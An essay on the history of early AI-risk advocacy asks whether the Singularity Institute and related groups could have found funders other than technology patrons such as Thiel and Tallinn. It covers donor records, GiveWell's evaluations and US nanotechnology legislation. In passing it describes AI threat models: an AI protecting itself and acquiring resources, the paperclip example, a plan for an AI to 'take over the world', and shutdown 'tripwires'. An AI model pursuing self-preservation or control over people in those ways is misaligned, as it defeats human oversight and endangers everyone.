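# Did early AI risk advocates have a realistic alternative to funding from technology wealth?

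## The claim that nobody else would pay

AI risk is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Between 2000 and about 2014, a small number of people and institutes argued for it, and much of their money came from technology patrons, donors who had made their wealth in software, internet or computing businesses. A common defence is that universities, governments and the public took no interest, so the advocates had nobody else to fund them. The question still matters because the movement that grew from their work is now at odds with many scholars of the harms AI causes today, partly over its closeness to the technology industry.

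The earliest organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000 and which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first it meant to build a safe AI itself. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its tax forms up to 2006 gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its turn towards countering the dangers of AI to 2005. So anyone who declined to support the institute in 2002 was turning down an engineering project by outsiders at least as much as a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by 2013. Katja Grace,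 in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, recalls only about twenty people in the southern Bay Area who worried about AI in 2009, though many more commented on the relevant blogs.

The advocates' argument was roughly that an AI could in principle surpass humans at every cognitive task. Its abilities might then rise very fast, because it would also be good at designing machines, as the mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965. Such a system would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that protecting itself and acquiring resources would help it reach almost any goal. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a machine given the task of making paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The remedy would be to give the machine human values, which the advocates considered an extremely hard technical problem.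 None of this could be tested directly, since no such machine existed, and Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of the people at the two oldest institutes had a background in technical AI research, so a funder who looked for results or credentials would have found few.

AI risk advocates and AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power, have been openly hostile to each other since about 2020. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but think that talk of superintelligence weakens the governance of AI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says, more harshly, that some who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. According to Leclerc in *Closing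 the Gap*, a personal newsletter, technology wealth funds the safety side and progressive philanthropy funds the ethics side.

### The defence and the opposite view

Campos and Schiff offer a mild version of the defence. They write that the community that first worried about extreme risks from AI came before most of the institutions that would later address them, including academic ones. There was no specialised curriculum, university programme or credential, so funders had to back individuals and teams without the usual signs of competence. The claim that most of these institutions did not yet exist is weaker than the claim that universities or governments turned the advocates away, and it could be true even if the advocates never applied for a grant.

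The strongest version of the defence is that every other plausible funder refused, or would have refused, to support the advocates unless they dropped the extinction claim, so they had to choose between technology patrons and silence. This version is worth testing because it is the only one that excuses the outcome entirely.

The opposite view is that the advocates went to technologists because they shared the technologists' outlook and wanted to influence what they built. The shared outlook is easy to document. The two oldest institutes had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future, and the *Timeline of AI safety* describes the work of 2000 to 2012 as close to techno-utopianism, with Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders. Yudkowsky's writings shaped the "rationalist" subculture around the blog LessWrong. Campos and Schiff note that this subculture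 became prominent in the same Silicon Valley circles that produced most of the companies trying to build human-level AI.

The wish for influence is harder to date to before 2014. Campos and Schiff connect the turn towards industry and policymaking with the rise of effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good per unit of money or effort, which took its name in 2011. An insider's essay, *What just happened?*, criticises the community's unwillingness to challenge power structures, and its author admits voting down a critical post, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI. But OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the admission concerns later ties. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the coalition has sped up the technology it fears, but much of that charge also concerns the later period.

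Both views could be true, since advocates may have enjoyed the company of technology donors who were also the only people willing to fund them. Affinity explains why those donors agreed, but it isn't evidence about whether a research council would have refused.

### What "no interest" could mean

The phrase covers three separate claims, about universities, public funders and the public, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

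At least one university, Oxford, was willing to house the work and help it reach a donor. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of the book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom made his case to the university's development office when he learned that the philanthropist James Martin planned to fund future-minded research there. This doesn't show whether any university would have spent its own money, and the defence depends on that too.

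Public funders (research councils, ministries and agencies) mostly give money through calls for proposals and panels of reviewers. They may have given no grants because a panel turned an application down, because no call fitted the subject, or because nobody applied. The defence that nobody else would pay fits the first case well and the second fairly well, but it does not fit the third.

The public could have been an alternative if enough people had been willing to give small sums, join a group or write to their representatives. Campos and Schiff contrast AI, a technical issue of low public salience, with climate change and animal welfare, which their advocates framed early on as social problems. Low salience makes fundraising harder, but AI's salience may have been low partly because nobody had tried to raise it. The contrast with animal welfare suggests that advocates had some choice in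 how to frame the issue.

### Four questions for every source

If an agency paid for research on the ethics of robots, we can't simply infer that it would also have paid for research on human extinction. But the funding is still evidence, since it shows that officials would spend money on the hazards of a technology that did not yet exist.

Every funder sets conditions. A university would probably have wanted peer-reviewed papers and staff with doctorates, and a mass membership would have wanted a message short enough for a leaflet. Advocates could have met these demands, even if they found them irritating. But a funder who would support the work only if it left out extinction was asking them to give up their central claim.

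Early advocates may have mostly avoided asking governments for support. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter writes that worry about military applications is why "we" mostly did not approach government until two or three years earlier. The essay appeared in January 2025, which puts the first serious approaches at around 2022. Another commenter wishes that the community of ten years before had not believed that government would turn AI into a military project, because it might then have tried something else, and regrets how the message went to Silicon Valley. These are passing remarks made long after the fact, and they can't establish what every institute did in 2005 or 2010. If they are even roughly right, though, what looked like government indifference was partly the result of advocates not asking. Their reluctance could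 have been reasonable, since people afraid of powerful AI could hardly have accepted money from a government willing to pay only for weapons, but someone had to find out whether governments would in fact have insisted on that.

A different funder could have been available on easy terms and still made no difference to the later rift with AI ethics researchers. Effective altruists judge a grant by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. In Campos and Schiff's example, if ten other teams are pursuing the line of research that Alice's grant pays for, the grant has achieved much less than her results suggest. The same comparison applies to the choice of funder. If a research council had paid the Singularity Institute's bills from 2003, AI ethics researchers might still have objected to the extinction claim, or to the later careers of its adherents. Leclerc observes that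 safety researchers often end up as employees of the laboratories they study, while ethics researchers are more often adversaries of those laboratories and get less access and fewer resources. Those jobs could have produced the hostility no matter who had funded the institute in 2003.

The answers divide the advocates' decisions into forced and contingent choices. A choice was forced if the advocates had no other option they could take without giving up their central claim. It was contingent if they had such an option and knew about it at the time. Requiring that they knew about it guards against hindsight, since a three-person charity could not have applied to a programme it had never heard of, even if historians can now find that programme in an archive. Some choices will fit neither class, because nobody asked the funding source and no similar case shows how it would have answered.

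### How young fields find their money

Early private funding is common, and the best-known case in the history of warnings about extinction is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The conferences grew out of the manifesto against war that Bertrand Russell launched in 1955 with Albert Einstein's signature. Russell and his allies planned a meeting in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born American industrialist with interests in steel and railroads, had offered as early as 1955 to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the scientists now accepted. In a letter to Russell, *There are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*, Joseph Rotblat asked him to cable their agreement in principle and propose dates in early July. Twenty-three people attended in July 1957.

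Eaton paid in full for the first three conferences and helped pay for two more. He also likened the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958, called for friendship with the Soviet Union and presented himself as the movement's founder. By 1960 this was costing the scientists other funding. The Ford Foundation had declined to support them, partly because Pugwash seemed too political and partly because Eaton appeared to be paying for everything already. The second reason is relevant to the AI case because an early patron can put off other funders, and their absence then looks like a lack of interest. The American leaders of Pugwash publicly broke with Eaton that September, after they had found other sources of money. The scientists' official history of 1962 added that he had been only one of several possible funders, including the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. That may be true,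 but by then the scientists had a motive to make Eaton look replaceable. People who stayed with their first patrons likewise have a motive to overstate how much they needed them.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, offers more cases for comparison. He worked for Open Philanthropy, by then the main grantmaker for AI risk, and chose his cases partly for their similarity to that field in 2016. He studied bioethics most closely. From the 1960s, new medical powers such as heart transplants, and later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, supported the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown in 1971. Muehlhauser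 puts total funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Many doctors resented the newcomers, who tended to be more cautious than they were about new medical techniques. The newcomers could risk this resentment because their money did not come from the medical profession.

Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines, are closer in spirit to AI risk and did much worse. Philanthropists kept both fields alive for decades while cryobiologists and chemists avoided or opposed them. Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates provoked this by seeking popular attention before they had done much technical work and by disparaging established scientists in neighbouring fields. He is very unsure of this, and the simplest explanation is that the central claims were doubtful.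 These cases support the defence in that hostility from an established science can cut outsiders off from its funding, but they also weaken it because the outsiders may have helped cause that hostility.

Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly on money from many small donors, who gained nothing material from much of what the movements campaigned for. They are the best evidence that the public can fund a cause without a rich constituency. But they could also show people the forests and animals they wanted to protect, which AI risk advocates could not do with a thought experiment about paperclips.

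These cases can't show how often young fields depend on rich individuals, because Muehlhauser looked especially for cases in which philanthropists had tried to build a field. They do show that a field with an early private patron can have almost any level of access to other funding. Bioethics had support from private foundations and a federal agency at the same time, and the Pugwash scientists found other money within a few years. Private funding also doesn't prove that the donor controlled the message, as Eaton discovered.

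The source of the patron's wealth matters more. Eaton did not make nuclear weapons. The early conservative public-interest law firms in the United States, another of Muehlhauser's cases, relied on local businessmen, who generally dropped their free-market principles when state intervention favoured their own firms. A 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation advised the movement to depend less on business, and several conservative foundations moved their money accordingly. The AI risk advocates were more exposed than either group, since their patrons had made their fortunes in the industry that would have to build any dangerous AI, or in a neighbouring one.

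## The Singularity Institute and its private donors, 2000–2013

The Singularity Institute's first money came from two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In April 2001, after the tax authorities had recognised the institute as a charity, Yudkowsky (2001) invited the public to donate by cheque, credit card or PayPal. How much the Atkinses gave is unclear. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists donors whose lifetime gifts total $5,000 or more, but only if they want recognition. The Atkinses are not on the list, and neither is Robert Zahra, who gave $123,000 in 2007 alone.

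The sums were small at first. Brandon Reinhart, an outsider who was deciding whether to donate, worked through the tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that the institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. Until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to the filings, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer, so the founders may have been covering his pay themselves.

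Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had co-founded PayPal, changed the scale of the institute's funding. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in a drive from December 2005 to February 2006 and joined the board of advisers that February. Reinhart dates the steady rise in donations to 2006 and credits it to big donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts and Zahra's made up most of the institute's donations that year. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donors and admitted that he had been wrong. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), he warned that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut its services.

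Receipts reached $631,794 in 2009. In February 2011 Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and some of his colleagues spoke to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. They told him that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Thiel. Karnofsky (2011) published the figures as rough estimates, and they turned out to be low. If all of Thiel's $250,000 arrived in 2010, it came to about a third of that year's contributions. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has annual totals from the tax filings from 2010 onwards:

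| Year | Revenue | Contributions | Programme income | Sales of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 |

The programme income came from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and stopped after the institute sold the Summit in December 2012. The asset sales may include this sale.

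By early 2011 the institute had another wealthy supporter, Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and Kazaa who later helped pay for the Cambridge centre. He and Edwin Evans, a company founder, matched donations up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011. MIRI now credits Tallinn with $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000, although Tallinn's total runs to 2026 and includes matching funds. Thiel had given at least $225,000 by the end of 2007. If the foundation's total includes his personal gifts, he supplied at most about 37 per cent of the contributions from 2010 to 2013. That is still a heavy dependence on one man, but by 2013 the institute could probably have survived without him. Reinhart thought it could not have done so in the early years.

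Small donors made up part of the difference. The institute has had 4,813 contributors, many of whom found it through Yudkowsky's writing. At least four of the major donors of 2013 discovered it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that he began publishing online in 2010. Reinhart later gave $50,050. But many of the new supporters probably worked in technology too. Reinhart, who was familiar with games-industry conferences, noted that there were a lot of programmers on LessWrong.

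MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes the donors who have given $500,000 or more since 2000. Most of those it names made their money in software, internet businesses or cryptocurrency. None is a university, a research council or a government agency. However, the list does not show whom the institute asked for money.

### Working outside the university

The institute's original aim made a university unlikely to host it. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform the world. The institute planned to do this by building a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve its own design. That July it began developing Flare, a programming language for this purpose, but cancelled it in 2003.

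Yudkowsky had no university degree. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky first planned to speed up AI as much as possible, because he expected it to have good values by default. Timelines Wiki places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003. It must have been under way by April 2001, since he was already working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, and planning to win over other AI developers, the first outsiders he set out to persuade.

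Yudkowsky had no doctorate, host university or peer-reviewed papers in 2001, so he had little to show a research council. But a more conventional team would probably have done little better if it had also proposed to bring about the Singularity with a new programming language.

The institute's staff had doubts about academic life. Michael Vassar, its president from 2009, wanted to set up a group of scientists who could do ambitious work, in Murray's words, "without worrying about teaching or grant applications". The staff who spoke to Karnofsky said that publishing ideas generally useful for building AI could be dangerous, because someone else might build an unfriendly AI first. A university or a public funder would normally expect researchers to publish. If the advocates were right about the danger, some secrecy followed from their central claim, so they could not simply have given it up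 to please a funder.

Most of what the institute's researchers wrote was not secret. In 2009 the institute's fellows presented papers at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and Anna Salamon gave an invited talk on forecasting AI at the Santa Fe Institute. By early 2011 Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to publish in academic journals, partly to raise the institute's prestige. They had found that they could work on AI risk and still meet at least some academic expectations.

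There is very little evidence that the institute looked for grants. When Reinhart listed ideas for new income in April 2011, he began with grant writing and suggested that academics on LessWrong could help. In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director two years earlier, told Karnofsky that the staff were "trying out grant writing to see if that works", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Neither man mentions an earlier application to a public agency or an established foundation. A failed application would not appear as income in a tax filing, so one could have gone unrecorded. But Muehlhauser is unlikely to have described grant writing as something the staff were trying out if the institute had been turned down for years.

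In February 2005, ten months before Thiel's matching drive began, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in a deliberate effort to get closer to technology money. In the comments on Reinhart's draft, one person argued that Thiel would never have supported an institute in Atlanta. He pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which began to receive multi-million-dollar gifts a year or two after it moved from Florida to San Francisco. Another commenter saw no need to pay Bay Area prices, since few of the institute's staff were computer scientists. If the first commenter is right, the move was good fundraising, but it also shows that the institute was choosing its likely donors before it had Thiel's money to protect.

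### The Summits, DeepMind and Thiel

The institute founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author enthusiastic about the Singularity. The first summit, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, drew academics, entrepreneurs and futurists. Entry was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and take sponsorship. Programme income made up 17 per cent of the institute's revenue in 2010 and 30 per cent in 2011, but the event cost nearly as much as it brought in. The summit was mainly valuable for publicity and contacts. Reinhart reports that *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science* covered it and that hundreds of thousands of people watched online.

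The institute held the Summits of 2009 and 2011 in New York, outside Silicon Valley, but a conference about the Singularity was bound to attract people who were already excited by technology. The institute could have aimed at other audiences. Shulman's 2009 paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" might have interested specialists in nuclear policy, but he presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. That budget would have paid for a meeting with arms-control experts or science officials, though it is unclear whether many of them would have come.

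Participants have since given different accounts of who was ready to listen. In letters to the journalist Cade Metz, Davis (2025) argues that Yudkowsky succeeded where Kurzweil did not because his philosophy was credible to "Silicon Valley types already fluent in the language of science and technology". Vassar told Metz in the same exchange that he and Yudkowsky had found the general public, including cab drivers and people in shops, more reasonable about extinction than educated elites. Vassar, speaking in 2025, didn't say when they had noticed this. If it was by 2010, they knew of another audience and mostly did not pursue it.

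The institute's connections also helped start DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded it in 2010, first met the idea of general AI, meaning AI able to do most of what a human mind can, in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel as a possible investor. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and could not find them. Hagey also describes the introduction in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, and adds that Thiel's later conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI.

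The introduction shows a drawback of relying on Thiel. Someone who feared that AI would be built carelessly was in regular contact with Thiel, a technology investor, and so was well placed to bring him an AI company. An officer at a research council would have been much less useful to DeepMind. Still, DeepMind might have found other investors, and the introduction doesn't show that Thiel controlled what the institute said.

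Thiel later turned against the movement. It isn't clear when he stopped giving, but MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors, which means that it gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026. He had also supported people from the institute in other ways, investing $500,000 in the medical advisory company that Vassar left to co-found in 2012. Hagey presents Thiel as a critic of technological stagnation whose support for Yudkowsky inadvertently encouraged apocalyptic ideas about AI. He may never have agreed strongly with the warning about AI. That would help explain the break, since someone who thought technology was advancing too slowly could support an institute that promised to build the Singularity, then lose patience as its supporters became known for wanting to stop AI.

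### What a sceptical funder wanted

Karnofsky's exchanges with the institute are the best record of what it took to persuade a funder who was not already a supporter. By June 2010, readers had asked for his opinion of the institute several times, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). In the February 2011 conversation, he agreed that an unfriendly AI would threaten human existence and that a friendly one would bring enormous benefits, but he was not convinced that the institute's staff were the right people to build a friendly one.

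Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that many had attempted and few had managed, such as patents, publications or inventions that sold. The institute's papers were mostly in philosophy, whose relevance he doubted, and the people best placed to judge its arguments were largely ignoring them. Many impressive people spoke at the Summits, but few endorsed the institute's mission. He suggested the staff use their insights to make something harmless, such as software for translation or speech recognition. They disagreed because they feared such work would also help others build dangerous AI.

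When Karnofsky asked about endorsements, the institute's staff named Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. Karnofsky replied that talking to Tallinn might help change his mind. A university laboratory would have named professors, but the institute relied on its donors for credibility as well as money.

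Karnofsky and Tallinn corresponded that May and June, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. Tallinn quoted a leading AI developer at Google who had told a conference in Oxford that people in his field should listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn also wanted the institute to develop more safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, but he admitted that it was hard to put a value on such work so far in advance. Tallinn, a donor, and Karnofsky, a sceptic, both wanted more technical results, but Tallinn was willing to pay before he had them.

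In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's approach could make an AI catastrophe more likely, and that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would give people information and leave the decisions to them. He also doubted the competence of the organisation, which had lost $118,803 to theft by a contractor in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. Muehlhauser read a draft and wrote that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong in ways that the institute had not yet explained clearly. He promised in a comment under the post that comprehensive changes were under way, and later published a full reply. Karnofsky said that Muehlhauser's frankness had raised his opinion of the institute.

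Karnofsky wanted better management, clearer arguments and evidence of ability. The institute could supply those, and he had not asked it to give up its claim about extinction. It sold the Singularity Summit, changed its name and concentrated on mathematical research. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky became executive director, gave it $500,000 in 2016 and has now given about $15.9 million in total, nearly ten times as much as the Thiel Foundation.

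This doesn't prove that a research council would have changed its mind in the same way. Karnofsky read LessWrong and accepted premises that a panel of computer scientists might have dismissed. Open Philanthropy's money also came largely from a Facebook fortune, so he brought the institute a more demanding patron but not an alternative to technology wealth.

The institute's existing supporters had asked for less. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met had relied on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. This kind of reasoning, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", lets a huge promised benefit outweigh any doubt about whether the promise is credible. The staff had rejected the argument in 2011, but donors who accepted it had little reason to insist on publications or sound accounts. Their donations kept the institute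 running but probably delayed the improvements that other funders would have wanted.

### The plan to build a safe superintelligence

The institute's plans also affected how widely it could have raised money, and its supporters still disagree about what those plans were. Dai says that until about 2013 its central plan was to build a world-altering Friendly AI itself, and that people could have seen at the time that this was a bad idea. In his view, a small team could easily overlook hidden safety problems and would have had to build its own controversial theory of ethics into the machine. Success would have given a handful of people power over everyone else, and most of the world would not have trusted them with it. He also thinks the plan predictably inspired competitors, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

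Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, denies that this was the main plan. He had spent several hours a week with the institute's researchers for about a decade, and in his experience they wanted to make technical progress on safety, build a wider research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. Dai had originally written that the institute planned for its AI to "take over the world". Habryka particularly objected to this wording, and Dai removed it. After rereading some old discussions, Habryka accepted that the debate had been real and that some people had argued for simply building the machine.

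Dai and Habryka disagree largely because Dai is writing about the years before 2013, while Habryka knew the institute mainly afterwards. The evidence favours Dai for the earlier period. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then to build one. Even the institute's 2013 mission statement, which puts research and advice first, ends with a commitment to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

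Such a plan had few possible funders. Supporters had to trust a small private group with a machine that could change everyone's future, and accept that the group might keep some of its work secret. A wealthy individual could decide to do that after a few conversations. A government would probably have wanted to control the project, and a movement with thousands of members would have had to explain why these particular people deserved so much power.

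The institute knew of an alternative. In 2004 Dai suggested that it put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying ways to make humans more intelligent. A campaign of warnings would have needed much less trust from supporters and would still have focused on the extinction claim.

The physicist Steven Byrnes, replying to Dai, doubts that this would have been better. He argues that if somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway, a bad plan could still have been the best one available. He also thinks that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions encouraged companies such as DeepMind more than his intention to build an AI did. If so, a campaign of warnings would have carried some of the same risk. This is a serious objection to the wisdom of Dai's strategy, but it doesn't show that the Institute had no choice of donors, because it doesn't address whether anyone would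 have funded that strategy.

### Credentials or preference

Up to about 2005, a lack of credentials explains much of the institute's reliance on private donors. It had no executive director until March 2004 and could not have met the usual requirements of a public grant. To survive, it had little choice but to accept money from the Atkinses and then from Thiel. Founding a separate organisation to build the machine was a preference, however, and it was part of the reason the lack of credentials mattered so much. Yudkowsky could have earned a degree or looked for an academic partner, but that would have taken years, and he wanted to build the machine soon.

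By 2009 a lack of credentials explains much less of the institute's reliance on private donors. It had people who could speak at academic conferences, and from 2010 its stated mission included support for a wider research community. It was also not desperate for money. When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 whether more funding would let it expand, the staff said they had no immediate plans to expand. They wanted a small surplus for conferences and new recruits, and thought they might one day need several million dollars a year to build a friendly AI. They therefore had little reason to spend months on grant applications, but they can't be said to have run out of options.

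The Summits and the plan to build the machine were also preferences, and they suited the institute's existing donors. A more modest project, such as a study of AI forecasting run by Salamon with a university partner, would not have required anyone to hide the extinction claim. Its chances of being funded would have depended on what public agencies were willing to support at the time.

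## Government money for the ethics of nanotechnology and robots, 2000–2014

In April 2000, three months before the founding of the Singularity Institute, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that intelligent robots could replace the human species. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism might copy itself. A small group might also need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

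Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it was then only a small step to robots that made evolved copies of themselves. He got the idea partly from Ray Kurzweil, later a partner in the Singularity Summit, who looked forward to people merging with their machines. Joy thought Kurzweil was understating the danger. He also noted that companies were developing these technologies, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, and that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". If he was right, public or charitable money would have to fund the warnings.

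In July 2000 Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership, wrote that Joy's essay was getting a lot of "buzz" and that Joy had repeated his worries on CNN and at forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute. Joy had also co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology. So in the year the Singularity Institute began, someone with a record in both industry and government was publicly making a claim close to the institute's.

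### From Joy's essay to Congress

In April 2003 the US House Committee on Science held a hearing on the effects of nanotechnology on society. The committee's briefing for members, printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), credited Joy with energising the debate but said many experts considered his predictions science fiction. It also mentioned Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of intelligent, self-replicating robots threaten humanity.

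By then the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic science outside medicine, had tried to pay for research on the social consequences of nanotechnology and had failed. It invited such work in its calls for proposals in the 2001 financial year, but few researchers applied and none won a grant. A review panel of the National Academy of Sciences blamed the design of the competition. The NSF had given none of the nanotechnology money to its social science directorate, so social scientists had to compete for grants meant mainly for physicists and engineers. Applicants for research centres could choose from six optional activities, only one of which was studying society, and the committees that judged them had no social scientists.

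The government was more interested in the subject than the grants it awarded in 2001 suggest. Officials had asked for proposals but received few, so they changed the rules. For 2003, the NSF required applicants for nanotechnology fabrication centres to address the effects on society, and it involved its social science directorate.

The committee heard from people who feared a catastrophe and people who did not. Kurzweil told members that self-replication was the real controversy in nanotechnology and that society should spend far more on defences against its misuse. Christine Peterson spoke for the Foresight Institute, a charity she had founded with the engineer Eric Drexler to prepare society for advanced nanotechnology. She complained that policymakers had so far listened only to people concerned with the near term.

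Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, gave the best argument against funding research on the distant dangers. She said that money was limited and that nobody knew enough about the toxicity of particles that companies were already putting into products. She also pointed out that the federal programme did not list self-replicating machines among its technical goals, though she didn't claim they were impossible. Colvin would have benefited from the priorities she recommended, because her NSF-funded centre studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Still, Peterson agreed that the near-term work needed more money, and a government that had to choose could reasonably have funded that work first.

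Some members of Congress were more interested in artificial intelligence than the scientists were. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, asked the witnesses how long it would be before AI surpassed human intelligence. Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, and the political theorist Langdon Winner hoped it would never happen, according to a summary of the session, the House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Another member asked whether nanotechnologists were trying to create a successor species.

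Three weeks later Sherman persuaded the committee to add "nonhuman intelligence" to the research on social and ethical concerns that the nanotechnology bill would require. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that he considered nanotechnology as explosive as nuclear technology. He also wanted the government to spend 5 per cent of its nanotechnology research budget on studying the consequences for society, as Colvin had suggested, but the committee voted this down. In the undated *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls thinking that humanity's last decision might be whether its successors were carbon-based or silicon-based.

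The full House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 that May. According to the American Institute of Physics report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), members spent most of the almost three-hour debate on possible effects on society. They did not always give priority to the more immediate hazard, and rejected an amendment that would have specified research on toxicology.

### What the act of 2003 required

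The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December, authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also ordered a research programme on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme was to set up a centre to study the social implications of nanotechnology and recommend ways to prevent problems. The act also required a study by the National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies, on whether the country needed standards or guidelines for developing nanotechnology responsibly. That study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

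By the end of 2003, federal law required officials to consider AI more capable than humans as part of a multibillion-dollar research programme. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that governments had no interest.

In the act, Congress did not mention extinction or reserve any share of the money for research on social concerns, and an authorisation only permits later spending. Congress was also concerned with AI that people might develop using nanotechnology, which the Singularity Institute's seed AI might not need. An applicant would have had to argue that seed AI and nanotechnology were connected, but this would not have been hard, because Joy had already argued that electronic components made from single molecules would provide the computing power for intelligent robots.

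### Drexler, Smalley and the missing study

Drexler's experience shows what could happen to someone who approached the government with a warning of catastrophe. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. He thought they could cure diseases and end pollution, but he also warned that runaway copies could reduce the living world to dust in days, a danger that became known as "gray goo". He worried about AI too, and wrote that both replicating assemblers and "thinking machines" threatened life on Earth.

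Drexler had much in common with the early AI risk advocates. He worked through a small charity, and he both wanted and feared a technology that did not exist and that established scientists doubted would ever exist. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had published in scientific journals.

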